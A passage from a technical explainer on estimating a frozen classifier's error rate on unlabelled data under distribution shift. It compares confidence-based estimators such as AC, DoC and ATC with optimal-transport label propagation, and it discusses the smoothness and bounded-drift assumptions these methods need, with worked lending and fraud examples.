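Even if the expected error rate is known exactly, the number of errors in a particular batch varies by chance. If the model is calibrated and the predictions are independent, each prediction is like a toss of a coin with its own bias. The number of correct predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, whose variance is the sum of $s_i(1-s_i)$ over the batch. For 500 predictions with the same mix of confidences as the ten target predictions above, the estimated error rate would be 19.8%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3 percentage points on either side. In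 simulations with a calibrated model, intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The bands then used in NannyML's monitoring library, which makes the same accuracy estimate, were far too wide. (Two of the paper's authors work at NannyML.) Neither kind of interval accounts for a loss of calibration.

Calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate measures other than the error rate, which matters when one answer is rare. Suppose a fraud model lets through 10,000 payments with an average fraud probability of 0.3% and blocks 50 with an average of 60%. The expected number of frauds is 30 in each group, so the model misses an estimated half of all fraud. Yet its estimated error rate is only about 0.5%, because the 30 missed frauds and the 20 legitimate payments it is expected to have blocked are divided by all 10,050 payments.

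To compare the three methods, Kivimäki and colleagues simulated covariate shift with two input features and seven types of model, none of them a neural network. The shift raised the share of hard-to-classify cases from 20% to as much as 60%. Each batch contained 500 predictions, closer to what an operator would have than the thousands or tens of thousands in earlier tests. In the first scenario, a straight line separated the two classes. Under the largest shift, the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees, fell from 91.7% to 88.6%. After calibration on source data, AC was off by 1.1 points on average, about what sampling noise alone would produce in a batch of 500. DoC was off by 1.5 points and ATC by 6.2. Assuming that accuracy had not changed would have given an error of only about three points.

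ATC did worst with a nearest-neighbor model, which classifies each case by a vote among the most similar training cases. The vote shares take only a few distinct values, which leaves many predictions tied, and no threshold puts the right share of them below it. The estimate was off by 22 points even before any shift. An operator can catch this by checking whether the threshold reproduces the known error rate on a second set of source data.

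The paper reports that, with no shift, DoC was off by 8.5 points for an uncalibrated naive Bayes model (a simple method that treats features as independent). This is hard to explain, because without shift mean confidence should be the same on source and target data, so DoC should return the source error rate. The comparison between AC and ATC doesn't depend on that figure.

### Why calibration rarely survives a shift

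Calibration is a property of averages. Suppose a model gives 0.80 confidence to two groups of borrowers of equal size. It is correct for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, so it is calibrated at that confidence level. If the second group grows to three quarters of the total, only 75% of the predictions at 0.80 confidence are correct. The model is now overconfident, even though neither the model nor its accuracy within each group has changed.

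According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), AC and ATC both require $P(y \mid x)$ to stay the same. The borrower example shows that this condition is not enough for AC. AC is reliable under every covariate shift only if the model's confidence equals the true probability of being right for each individual input. Source data usually can't establish this, because most inputs occur only once.

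In the second scenario of Kivimäki and colleagues' simulation, the labels depended on the distance from a circle, which two of the models, logistic regression and naive Bayes, were too simple to learn. After recalibration, their calibration errors on the source data were only 0.1% and 0.4%. When the share of hard cases rose to 60%, their accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, and AC was off by 27 points for logistic regression and 15 for naive Bayes. For XGBoost, which had learned the circle, AC was off by one point. Across all the models and shifts in this scenario, AC's error after recalibration had a correlation of 0.99 with the calibration error on the target data.

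Li and colleagues note that models trained on imbalanced classes tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, and that adjusting all confidences the same way may not fix this. Suppose a loan model is 2 percentage points overconfident when it predicts repayment, which it does for 90% of applicants, and 18 points underconfident when it predicts default for the other 10%. The gaps cancel, so the model looks calibrated overall. If predictions of default rise to 30%, the average gap becomes 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 18 = −4 points, and AC overstates the error rate by 4 points. Li and colleagues fit a separate parameter for each class and combine several confidence scores. They report that this cut estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with the best existing methods.

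The estimate can also fail on inputs unlike anything in the source data, because neither training nor calibration has tied the model's confidence to its accuracy on such inputs. Guillory and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs and tested on sketches of the same objects. Its average confidence on the sketches was well above its accuracy. The problem may be smaller for large models. In a review of earlier work, *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes better calibration under shift to larger models and more pretraining data.

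### Tests on images and text

Guillory and colleagues' experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tried to predict their accuracy on other collections, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Assuming that accuracy would not change gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Standard measures of the distance between two data sets predicted accuracy less well than AC did. The regression version of DoC cut the prediction error by nearly half compared with the other methods. They also tried the difference in average entropy, which is measured in bits and so can't be subtracted directly from an accuracy. Used in a regression, it predicted accuracy better than the distance measures but not as well as DoC.

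A year later, Garg and colleagues compared the three methods on a wider range of data, using the plain subtraction for DoC. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data.

| Target data | AC | DoC | ATC with confidence | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
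| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| New subtypes (13 classes) | 21.6 | 21.2 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| New subtypes (26 classes) | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row. Entropy did better than confidence in some rows and worse in one. AC and DoC were usually close, as expected once temperature scaling has removed most of the source gap. On satellite images they differed by 8 points, so the model must still have been miscalibrated on its source data.

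The last two rows are the most worrying for an operator. In these tests, networks trained on broad categories were tested on subtypes missing from the training data, as might happen to a fraud model when a new kind of fraud appears. All the estimates were far off, and ATC was still wrong by 18 to 20 points on one of the two tests. Fitting a regression to DoC helped less than its earlier results might suggest. On another set of new subtypes, a regression fitted to familiar subtypes under other shifts reduced DoC's error from 24 points to 13, while ATC, with no regression, was off by 10.

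Garg and colleagues also describe a simple case in which ATC is provably right. The model relies on one sound signal and one shortcut, a feature that usually agrees with the label but has no real connection to it. When the shortcut agrees with the label, the model is always right and its confidence is above the threshold, so all the errors and low-confidence predictions occur when the shortcut disagrees. Suppose the shortcut disagrees in 10% of the source data and the model gets a fifth of those cases wrong. The error rate is then 2%, so the threshold is set to leave 2% of predictions below it. If the shortcut disagrees in half of the target data and those cases are otherwise the same, the error rate and the ATC estimate both rise to 10%.

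The result depends on the cases within each group staying the same. If the cases where the reliable signal is clearest disappear, the share of errors can rise faster than the share of low-confidence predictions, and ATC then underestimates the error rate.

A more recent study, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026), compared ATC and AC by estimating the accuracy of four image networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted in six ways at five intensities. The mean absolute error was 0.049 for ATC and 0.091 for AC. The networks were well calibrated on clean images, with calibration errors between 0.008 and 0.017, so AC's inaccuracy came almost entirely from calibration lost under corruption. DoC would have done about as badly as AC, because the source gap it corrects for was less than two points. Using perturbation consistency instead of confidence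 in ATC raised the error to 0.124.

In a separate test of 14 networks on the standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38 under four kinds of noise. With that much overconfidence, a network with an average confidence of 0.85 would have an error rate of 53%, but the AC estimate would be 15%. The networks and images differed from those in the first test, so ATC's small error in the first test may not carry over to these kinds of noise.

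These results seem to contradict Kivimäki and colleagues' simulation, in which ATC was usually the worst of the three. This is probably because the two sets of models react differently to a shift. The confidence of image networks falls too little when the images degrade, and ATC's stronger reaction partly makes up for this. Several models in the simulation stayed nearly calibrated, so the same reaction made ATC overshoot. Studies also disagree about the effect of recalibration. Guillory and colleagues found that AC did better without temperature scaling, while Garg and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved nearly every estimate. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that differences in calibration error, which neither study reported, explain the disagreement.

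The choice between AC and ATC therefore depends mostly on how the model behaved in past shifts. AC is the better choice if confidence fell about as much as accuracy in old labelled batches, and ATC probably is if accuracy fell much further. A large spread between the estimates on a new batch, like the 20% to 50% in the loan example, is a reason to get labels soon. Close agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because all three use the same confidences and a run of confident errors would make them all wrong.

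### Why no method works for every shift

Better scores and larger batches can't remove the need for an assumption. Suppose inputs come in two kinds, $u$ and $v$, which are equally common in the source data. The label is 1 with probability 0.8 at $u$ and 0.1 at $v$. The model predicts 1 at $u$ and 0 at $v$, so it is wrong on 20% of the $u$ cases and 10% of the $v$ cases, for an overall error rate of 15%.

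In the target data, 80% of the inputs are $u$. The operator sees this, but has no labels. If this is covariate shift, the label probabilities at $u$ and $v$ are the same as before, and the error rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 18\%.$$

The same inputs could also result from a change in class frequencies alone. In the source data, 45% of the labels were 1. Eight ninths of the cases labelled 1 were at $u$, and so were two elevenths of those labelled 0. If these proportions within each class stay the same, $u$ makes up 80% of the inputs only if about 87.4% of the labels are now 1. The label is then 1 for about 97.1% of the $u$ cases and 48.6% of the $v$ cases. The model is now almost always right at $u$ and wrong about half the time at $v$:

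$$0.8 \times 0.029 + 0.2 \times 0.486 = 12\%.$$

The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, but the error rate has risen to 18% in the first and fallen to 12% in the second. If the model was calibrated on the source data, with confidences of 0.8 at $u$ and 0.9 at $v$, then AC and DoC each estimate an error rate of 18% in both cases. Average entropy also rises from 0.60 to 0.67 bits in both, so an operator who took the rise as a sign of more errors would be wrong in the second case. With no restriction on how the labels might change, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

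Suppose an operator knows the source data perfectly, labels included, and the exact distribution of the target inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that the error rate of an arbitrary classifier on the target data is still *identifiable*, meaning that this information determines it, only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible $P_T(y \mid x)$.

If only one relation between inputs and labels is possible, the operator can calculate the error rate from it, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose two relations, A and B, are possible and differ for some inputs that occur in the target data. Suppose also that the classifier answers 0 wherever the label 1 is more likely under A than under B, and 1 wherever it is less likely. This classifier is wrong more often under A wherever the two relations differ, so its overall error rate is higher under A. The operator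 has the same information in both cases, so no method can give the correct error rate in both.

The proof concerns arbitrary classifiers, so a particular one can be an exception. Its extra errors on some inputs under A might exactly offset its extra errors on others under B, but an operator would need to know A and B to recognize this. So in practice, any method that always gives the right answer under one kind of shift will be wrong under some other kind.

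An assumption that determines the relation also gives a way to calculate the error rate. Under covariate shift, the operator can weight each labelled source case by how much more or less common its input has become, $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. In the example, the weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for $u$ and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for $v$. Errors at $u$ were 10% of all source cases and errors at $v$ were 5%, so the estimated target error rate is 1.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 18%. This requires every kind of target input to appear in the source data, because only source cases can be weighted. If only class frequencies changed, the weights are $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ instead, and the same source errors give 12%.

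The new class frequencies can often be estimated without labels, but the estimates may be rough. The perturbation-consistency study tested networks on retinal scans from four classes. One class, drusen (deposits under the retina), made up 8% of the training scans and 25% of the test scans. Correcting the networks' outputs for the true frequencies raised the share of drusen cases they recognized from 14% to 53%. It also narrowed the gap between the networks' accuracy and the stability of their predictions. When the frequencies were instead estimated from the unlabelled scans, the gap narrowed less than half as much.

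Smoothness, the assumption that labels change little between nearby inputs from one step to the next, is another way to restrict the possible relations.

Some methods estimate error from disagreement between models instead of confidence, but they also need assumptions. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) train an ensemble to find the deployed model's mistakes. They flag each target input on which most of the ensemble disagrees with the model, give it a label different from the model's, retrain the ensemble with these labels included, and repeat. The final share of flagged inputs is the estimated error rate. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the method's estimation error was at least 70% lower than that of existing methods.

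Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate under conditions on the ensemble, without assuming a particular kind of shift. The ensemble must usually be right where the deployed model is right, and it must keep disagreeing with the model on inputs already flagged. On the model's remaining mistakes, the ensemble's members must either be right or disagree with each other. Whether these conditions hold depends on the target labels. If the labels change while the inputs stay the same, an ensemble trained on source data will tend to repeat the deployed model's outdated answers, and the estimated error rate will barely change.

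Kivimäki and colleagues recommend using confidence-based estimates only where concept drift is unlikely, and adding a separate monitor for inputs outside the range of the source data.

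## What the gradual smoothness assumption requires

An operator who assumes covariate shift can reuse old labels only for kinds of input that occur in the source data. If the data keep moving, they eventually fall outside that range. Koebler and colleagues assume instead that the data move in small steps and that the labels move with them. Their method links each new batch to the one before it and passes the old labels along the links. They prove a bound on the resulting estimate's error, but only under a condition much stricter than "gradual" usually means.

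### Carrying old labels forward

The links come from *optimal transport*, the problem of turning one set of points into another at the lowest total cost. A *coupling* is a table of how much weight goes from each old point to each new one. The amounts leaving an old point must add up to its full weight, and so must the amounts arriving at a new point. The optimal coupling has the lowest average cost. When the cost $c$ is the distance between linked points, as it usually is, this lowest average is the Wasserstein distance.

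Suppose a lender has labels for two borrowers, one who earned 2,000 dollars a month and defaulted and one who earned 4,000 and repaid. A month later, three new borrowers apply, earning 2,100, 3,100 and 4,100. Each old borrower has a weight of 1/2, and each new one must receive a weight of 1/3. In the optimal coupling, the borrower earning 2,100 receives all of that weight from the defaulter, and the one earning 4,100 receives it all from the repayer. The borrower earning 3,100 receives 1/6 from each and is therefore assigned a 50% probability of default.

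In the third month the borrowers earn 2,200, 3,200 and 4,200. Each is linked to the closest borrower of the second month, and through that borrower to the labelled ones. Writing $\gamma_i(x_{i-1} \mid x_i)$ for the share of a new point's weight that comes from each point in the previous batch, the method multiplies these tables together and averages the original labels:

$$\Psi_t(x_0 \mid x_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \gamma_i(x_{i-1} \mid x_i), \qquad \hat P(y \mid x_t) = \sum_{x_0} \Psi_t(x_0 \mid x_t)\, P_0(y \mid x_0).$$

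The product is a matrix product, which adds up all the routes from $x_t$ back to $x_0$. The estimated error rate is the average probability, under the inherited labels, that the model's prediction is wrong. If the lender's model predicts repayment for anyone earning more than 2,150, the estimate for the second month is (0 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 17%. For the third month it is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50%, because the model now predicts that the lowest earner will repay.

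The method uses the model's answers but not its confidence or entropy. Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression on income, so that its confidence depends only on how far an income is from the 2,150-dollar threshold. Between the second and third months, the lowest earner stays 50 dollars from the threshold and the other two move further away, so average entropy falls slightly even though the estimated error rate triples.

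For images, Koebler and colleagues compare the outputs of one of the network's last layers instead of the raw pixels. Two images with the same outputs at that layer then have a distance of zero, even if their labels differ. To speed up the matching, they also use "entropic regularization", which penalizes couplings that concentrate on a few links and is unrelated to the model's predictive entropy. If the penalty is too strong, the matching links each new point about equally to all the old ones and assigns it little more than their average label.

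### Gradual shifts and smooth shifts

In a gradual shift, as defined earlier, the joint distribution of inputs and labels moves by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\Delta_t$ at each step. Koebler and colleagues call a shift *gradually Lipschitz smooth* if it meets two conditions. The inputs alone must move by at most $\varepsilon_t$ at each step, and there must be a constant $L_t$ such that, for any new input $x$ and any input $x'$ from the step before, the label distributions differ by at most $L_t$ times the cost of moving between them:

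$$W\bigl(P_t(X), P_{t-1}(X)\bigr) \le \varepsilon_t, \qquad W\bigl(P_t(Y \mid x),\, P_{t-1}(Y \mid x')\bigr) \le L_t\, c(x, x').$$

With two possible labels, set one unit apart, the second condition becomes simpler. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label 1 at step $t$. Then the condition is

$$|p_t(x) - p_{t-1}(x')| \le L_t\, c(x, x').$$

For example, if $L_t = 0.2$ per thousand dollars of income, and a borrower this month and a borrower last month have incomes 500 dollars apart, their probabilities of default can differ by at most 0.1.

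Every smooth shift is gradual, with $\Delta_t = (1 + L_t)\varepsilon_t$. Moving last month's inputs to this month's along the optimal coupling takes an average distance of at most $\varepsilon_t$. Changing the labels that still differ adds at most $L_t$ times the distance each case has moved, or at most $L_t\varepsilon_t$ on average. A gradual shift need not be smooth, because it can change the labels without moving the inputs.

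### Why the estimate can't be far off

If a shift is gradually Lipschitz smooth, the true error rate $e_t$ and the estimate $\hat e_t$ satisfy

$$|e_t - \hat e_t| \le \sum_{i=1}^{t} L_i\, \varepsilon_i .$$

(The subscript inside the sum appears as $t$ instead of $i$ in the paper.) With $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at every step, the estimate is within 2 percentage points after one step and within 20 after ten. After fifty steps the bound is 100 points, which any estimate would satisfy.

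The proof for two labels starts from a single input $x_t$. The model is wrong with probability $p_t(x_t)$ if it answers 0 and $1 - p_t(x_t)$ if it answers 1. Either way, an error in the label probability causes an equally large error in the probability that the model is wrong, so it is enough to limit the error in the inherited label probabilities.

Now take one route back to the labelled data, from $x_t$ through $x_{t-1}$ and so on to $x_0$. The label probability at one end can't differ from that at the other by more than the sum of the differences along the way, and smoothness limits each of these:

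$$|p_t(x_t) - p_0(x_0)| \le \sum_{i=1}^{t} |p_i(x_i) - p_{i-1}(x_{i-1})| \le \sum_{i=1}^{t} L_i\, c(x_i, x_{i-1}).$$

The last step is to average over all inputs and all routes. Because each coupling reproduces both of its batches exactly, the average cost of link $i$ over all routes is the average cost of coupling $i$. For an optimal coupling, this is the Wasserstein distance between the two batches of inputs, which is at most $\varepsilon_i$. Summing over the links gives the bound.

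The argument places no condition on the model. Its error rate can jump from one step to the next, and the estimate can jump with it, because the method checks the model's actual answers against the inherited labels.

Koebler and colleagues also state as a corollary that optimal couplings minimize the estimation error. Their proof shows only that optimal couplings minimize the upper bound, as they acknowledge in the appendix. A coupling with a higher cost can give a better estimate.

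### Two clusters on a circle

Two tight clusters of points with opposite labels sit on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1. At each step, both clusters rotate around the center by an angle $a$ in the same direction. A frozen model separates the original clusters with a straight line through the center, perpendicular to the line between them. It makes no errors until the clusters have rotated by 90°, then misclassifies every point until they have rotated by 270°.

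After one step, each cluster is $2\sin(a/2)$ from its own old position and $2\cos(a/2)$ from the old position of the other. Only the second distance matters for $L$, because that is where the labels differ. They differ completely, so $L$ must be at least $1/(2\cos(a/2))$. For $a$ below 90°, the cheapest coupling links each cluster to its own past, which makes $\varepsilon = 2\sin(a/2)$ and the bound for one step

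$$L\varepsilon = \frac{2\sin(a/2)}{2\cos(a/2)} = \tan(a/2).$$

| Turn per step | Distance to own old position | Distance to the other's | Smallest $L$ | Bound per step | Inherited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.087 | Right |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Right |
| 120° | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Wrong |
| 180° | 2.00 | 0 | None | None | Wrong |

At 10° a step, the matching is correct every time. The estimated error rate stays at 0% until the clusters cross the model's line and then jumps to 100%, exactly when the true error rate does. But the bound grows by 0.087 at every step and passes 1 at the twelfth, where it no longer guarantees anything, even though the estimate is still exact. The bound is this loose because it grows with the distance the points move, even though the linked points always have the same label.

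Smaller steps barely lower the total bound. For small angles, $\tan(a/2)$ is close to half the angle in radians, so the total bound is about half the total rotation. It reaches 1 after roughly 115°, whether the rotation takes twelve steps or a thousand. In Koebler and colleagues' test with rotating clusters, which turned by 2° a step, the estimate had an average error of 29 percentage points.

At 90°, both old positions are equally far away, so the matching can pick either one. Beyond 90°, the wrong cluster's old position is closer. Suppose the clusters turn by 10° a week. An operator who matches batches weekly gets the right answer, but one who matches them every 13 weeks sees a turn of 130°. The coupling that minimizes distance then links each cluster to the other's old position, 50° away, and gives an estimated error rate of 0% even though the model is wrong on every case. Linking each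 cluster to its own old position, 130° away, would have given the correct rate of 100%.

At 180° the clusters have swapped places. The inputs look the same as before, so $\varepsilon = 0$, but every label has changed, so no finite $L$ satisfies the condition. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) face the same problem in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, their theory of updating a model without labels. They require the two class averages to stay further apart than the distance they move in a step, because otherwise no one could tell whether the classes had swapped or stayed put.

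### What the condition rules out

The condition is strictest for an input that occurs both this month and last month. The distance is then zero, so $L$ times the distance is also zero, and the input's label probabilities can't change at all.

Suppose a bank's applicants look the same every month, but the probability of default rises by 0.01 a month for each kind of applicant. The Wasserstein distance between consecutive joint distributions is at most 0.01, so the shift is very gradual, but it isn't smooth for any value of $L$. If the model predicts repayment for everyone and 5% of applicants default at the start, its error rate rises from 5% to 29% in two years, while the matching estimate stays at 5%. No label-free method can detect this change, because the unlabelled data are the same with or without it.

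Where the inputs of two consecutive batches overlap, the condition is covariate shift. It also limits how labels can differ in places the data have only just reached. On the circle, the label at a given position eventually changes, but only after one cluster has left and before the other has arrived.

That leaves out many shifts that look harmless. If the two clusters are overlapping clouds instead of tight groups, every point on the plane could belong to either class, with a probability that depends on where the clouds are. As the clouds rotate, the probability at a given point changes, so no $L$ is large enough, however slowly they rotate. Strictly, this excludes Koebler and colleagues' rotating test data, because random noise spreads both classes over the whole plane. The theorem therefore can't explain why their estimate beat all the confidence-based ones on those data.

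Inflation breaks the condition too. A borrower on 3,000 dollars a month is slightly poorer in real terms each year, so the probability of default at that income rises. Smoothness guarantees a good estimate but isn't necessary for one, so the matching may still work. If everyone's income rises together, the coupling that minimizes squared distance correctly links each borrower to the one with the same income rank the month before.

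Koebler and colleagues use the squared distance as the cost in all their experiments, so the theorem requires label differences to stay below $L$ times the squared distance. Suppose the probability of default falls steadily by 0.2 for each extra thousand dollars of income, and distance is measured in thousands of dollars. For borrowers 1,000 dollars apart, $L$ has to be at least 0.2. For borrowers 100 dollars apart, the difference is 0.02 and the squared distance is 0.01, so $L$ has to be at least 2. At 10 dollars, it has to be at least 20. If incomes vary continuously, the required $L$ grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so no constant satisfies the assumption.

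#### Changes in the mix of cases

Some shifts satisfy the condition and still produce a bad estimate. A coupling uses the full weight of every old point, so the inherited labels always contain the same share of 1s as the source data. For the LendingClub loans, whose default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, the inherited default rate would have stayed at 15.6%.

The earlier example with two kinds of input, $u$ and $v$, shows how much this can matter. In that example, $u$ rose from 50% to 80% of the data. Label 1 had a probability of 0.8 at $u$ and 0.1 at $v$, and the model predicted 1 at $u$ and 0 at $v$. Under covariate shift, the true error rate was 18%.

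The matching method interprets the change as movement. It takes 30% of all cases from $v$ to $u$, and they keep their old labels. The inherited probability of label 1 at $u$ is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1}{0.8} = 0.54,$$

and the estimated error rate is 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 39%. This is 21 points too high. If $u$ and $v$ are a distance $d$ apart, $L = 0.7/d$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3d$, so the bound is also 0.21. The estimate is as wrong as the theorem allows. Spreading the change over thirty steps of one percentage point gives the same 39%, because the same cases end up moving the same distance.

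So the method works well when individual cases change, as when a sensor ages or incomes rise with inflation. It works badly when the cases stay the same but their mix changes, as when a lender starts to attract a different kind of customer. The unlabelled data may look identical in both situations, so an operator needs other information to judge which is more likely.

### Bounded drift in learning theory

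Theorists have studied slow change since the early 1990s, mostly with a different measure. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| .$$

Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on how far apart points are. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, used it to limit how fast the distribution of examples could change. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, kept the distribution of inputs fixed and let the correct labels drift, with the labelling rules at consecutive steps disagreeing on at most a share $\Delta$ of inputs. They compared the learner to a Rip van Winkle who wakes for one day at a time, answers a question about the world, and hears the right answer before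 he goes back to sleep.

Neither smoothness nor bounded drift implies the other. A slide of 0.01 a month at fixed inputs violates smoothness, but bounded drift allows it because its total variation is 0.01. The clusters on the circle are smooth at 10° a step, but their total variation reaches 1, the maximum, once they no longer overlap their old positions.

The reason these theorists can allow labels to change at fixed inputs is that their learner keeps receiving labels. The question then becomes how many old examples to use. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, explain the trade-off for a learner that trains on the latest $r$ examples. Too few examples leave a large sampling error, and too many include outdated ones. Up to constants, the total error is

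$$\sqrt{\nu / r} + r\Delta ,$$

where $\nu$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The best choice of $r$ gives an error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$. With $\nu = 10$, a drift of 0.00001 per example and all constants set to 1, the best window is about 2,900 examples. The sampling error is then about 0.058 and the error from outdated examples about 0.029.

Unlike earlier methods, Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need to know $\Delta$ in advance. It keeps doubling the window until the longer window gives noticeably different results from the shorter one.

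Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) refine these rates in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* for models that separate two classes with a flat boundary, when each label has a limited chance of being flipped. With unlimited computing power, a learner can get within about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ of the best possible error. Their polynomial-time algorithm has an error at most about $\Delta^{1/3}$ above the highest chance of a flip, which can be well above the best possible error. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, an adapted version gets within about $\Delta^{1/3}$ of the best possible error, and they give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better. They also point out that even when the total variation is small, the best boundary can move a long way in one step if few data points lie in the region it crosses.

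Bounded drift means that no event's probability changes by more than $\Delta$ per step. A frozen model's error rate is the probability that the model is wrong, so it also changes by at most $\Delta$ per step. If a model starts with an error rate of 5% and the drift is at most 0.01 a month, it could have any error rate up to 17% after a year. The operator can't determine $\Delta$ from unlabelled data alone, because it bounds the change in inputs and labels together.

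A bound that is good enough for learning may also be wrong for monitoring, and vice versa. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, criticize common measures of drift for reacting to changes that don't affect which model is best. In one of their examples, the relation between inputs and the average outcome stays fixed while the variance of the noise in the outcome rises from 0.12 to 2.72 over 200 steps. The best model is the same throughout, so someone training a model can safely use all the old data. But that model's average squared error rises more than twentyfold with no change in the inputs, and an operator monitoring errors needs to detect that rise.

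Smoothness can also refer to time alone. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, assumes that the total variation between the data at times $t$ and $t'$ is at most $L|t - t'|^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $L = 0.02$ per month and $\alpha = 1$, this limit reaches 1, the largest possible total variation, after 50 months, and the theory gives no reason to trust data older than that. In practice, old data can still be useful. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983, and giving recent data more weight helped when samples were large. In sixteen years of flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons and then changed back, and weighting all periods equally worked best with at least 250 flights a month.

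### Gradual domain adaptation

Koebler and colleagues' method is most closely related to *gradual domain adaptation*, which also starts from one labelled batch and a series of unlabelled ones, but aims to update the model rather than estimate the errors of a frozen one. In *gradual self-training*, the current model labels the next batch, a new model learns from those labels, and the process repeats.

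Kumar and colleagues tested this by classifying gender in portraits of American high school students. A network trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was right on 98% of other photographs from those years, but on only 75% of photographs from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it directly on its own labels for the later photographs raised accuracy to 77%, while retraining it in stages through the years in between raised accuracy to 84%.

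Their theory measures each step by the *largest* distance that any point has to move, separately for each class, and requires this distance $\rho$ to be smaller than the margin $1/R$ that the model keeps between the data and its boundary. It also requires the class frequencies to stay the same. With unlimited unlabelled data, the loss can then grow by a factor of at most

$$\beta = \frac{2}{1 - \rho R}$$

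at each step, and after $T$ steps it is at most $\beta^{T+1}$ times the original loss. If the points move by a fifth of the margin, $\beta$ is 2.5. A loss of 1% could become 98% after four steps, and after five the bound is useless. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss really does grow exponentially, roughly doubling every two steps.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with a linear one. They show that the new model's error on the new batch exceeds the old model's error on the old batch by at most an added amount, proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the batches plus a sampling term. Added amounts accumulate much more slowly than factors. With $n$ unlabelled points in each batch and an average distance $\Delta$ between consecutive batches, the final error is at most

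$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error on the source data. The product $T\Delta$ is the length of the path that the data take. As on the circle, cutting the same path into more steps doesn't shorten it, and the term $T/\sqrt n$ grows with every step. He and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of steps is best, which agrees with earlier experiments.

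The growth is linear, as in Koebler and colleagues' bound, but a linear bound isn't always the better one. Under Kumar and colleagues' result, the error stays at zero indefinitely if the classes are perfectly separable, the model starts with no errors and there are unlimited unlabelled data, whereas the linear bounds keep growing as the path gets longer. On the circle, the zero-error result covers any turn of less than 60° a step, because the clusters then move less than 1, which is their distance from the boundary.

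Kumar and colleagues measure the shift between stages by the largest distance moved, which matters when the mix of cases changes. In one experiment, they rotated handwritten digits by up to 60° in small steps, and gradual self-training reached 88% accuracy on the most rotated digits. In another, they kept the same start and end but replaced 5% of the nearly upright digits with strongly rotated ones at each of 20 intermediate stages. Accuracy on the rotated digits was 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate stages. Each stage is close to the next in total variation, and the average distance moved is small, but the digits that change go from nearly upright to strongly rotated in a single step.

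Gradual adaptation brings large gains when the data do change in order. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 97.0% on a benchmark of rotated digits for a method that models the change as a continuous flow. Gradual self-training scored 83.8%, and the best method that adapted directly from source to target scored 51.6%.

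Some work in this field allows the labelling function to change at fixed inputs. The bound in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) requires that the function change only slightly from step to step at most inputs. A decline of 0.01 a month would meet this requirement and would increase the bound.

The table applies three of the conditions to a single step of three shifts.

| One step | Gradually Lipschitz smooth? | Total variation | Each class moves less than the margin, with fixed frequencies? |
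|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 1 rises by 0.01 at every input | No | 0.01 | No |
| Two tight clusters turn by 10° | Yes, with a bound of 0.087 | 1 | Yes |
| 1% of cases move from $v$ to $u$ | Yes, with a bound of 0.007 | 0.01 | No |

An operator can't check any of these conditions fully without labels. He et al. note that $\Delta$ in their bound depends on the labels of the intermediate batches, which by assumption nobody has. To compute it from the distance between batches of features, they assume that the model's inputs can be converted into features whose relation to the label never changes. But this is covariate shift again, and it excludes a gradual change in how the same inputs relate to their labels.

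## Why an abrupt shift can leave a model confidently wrong
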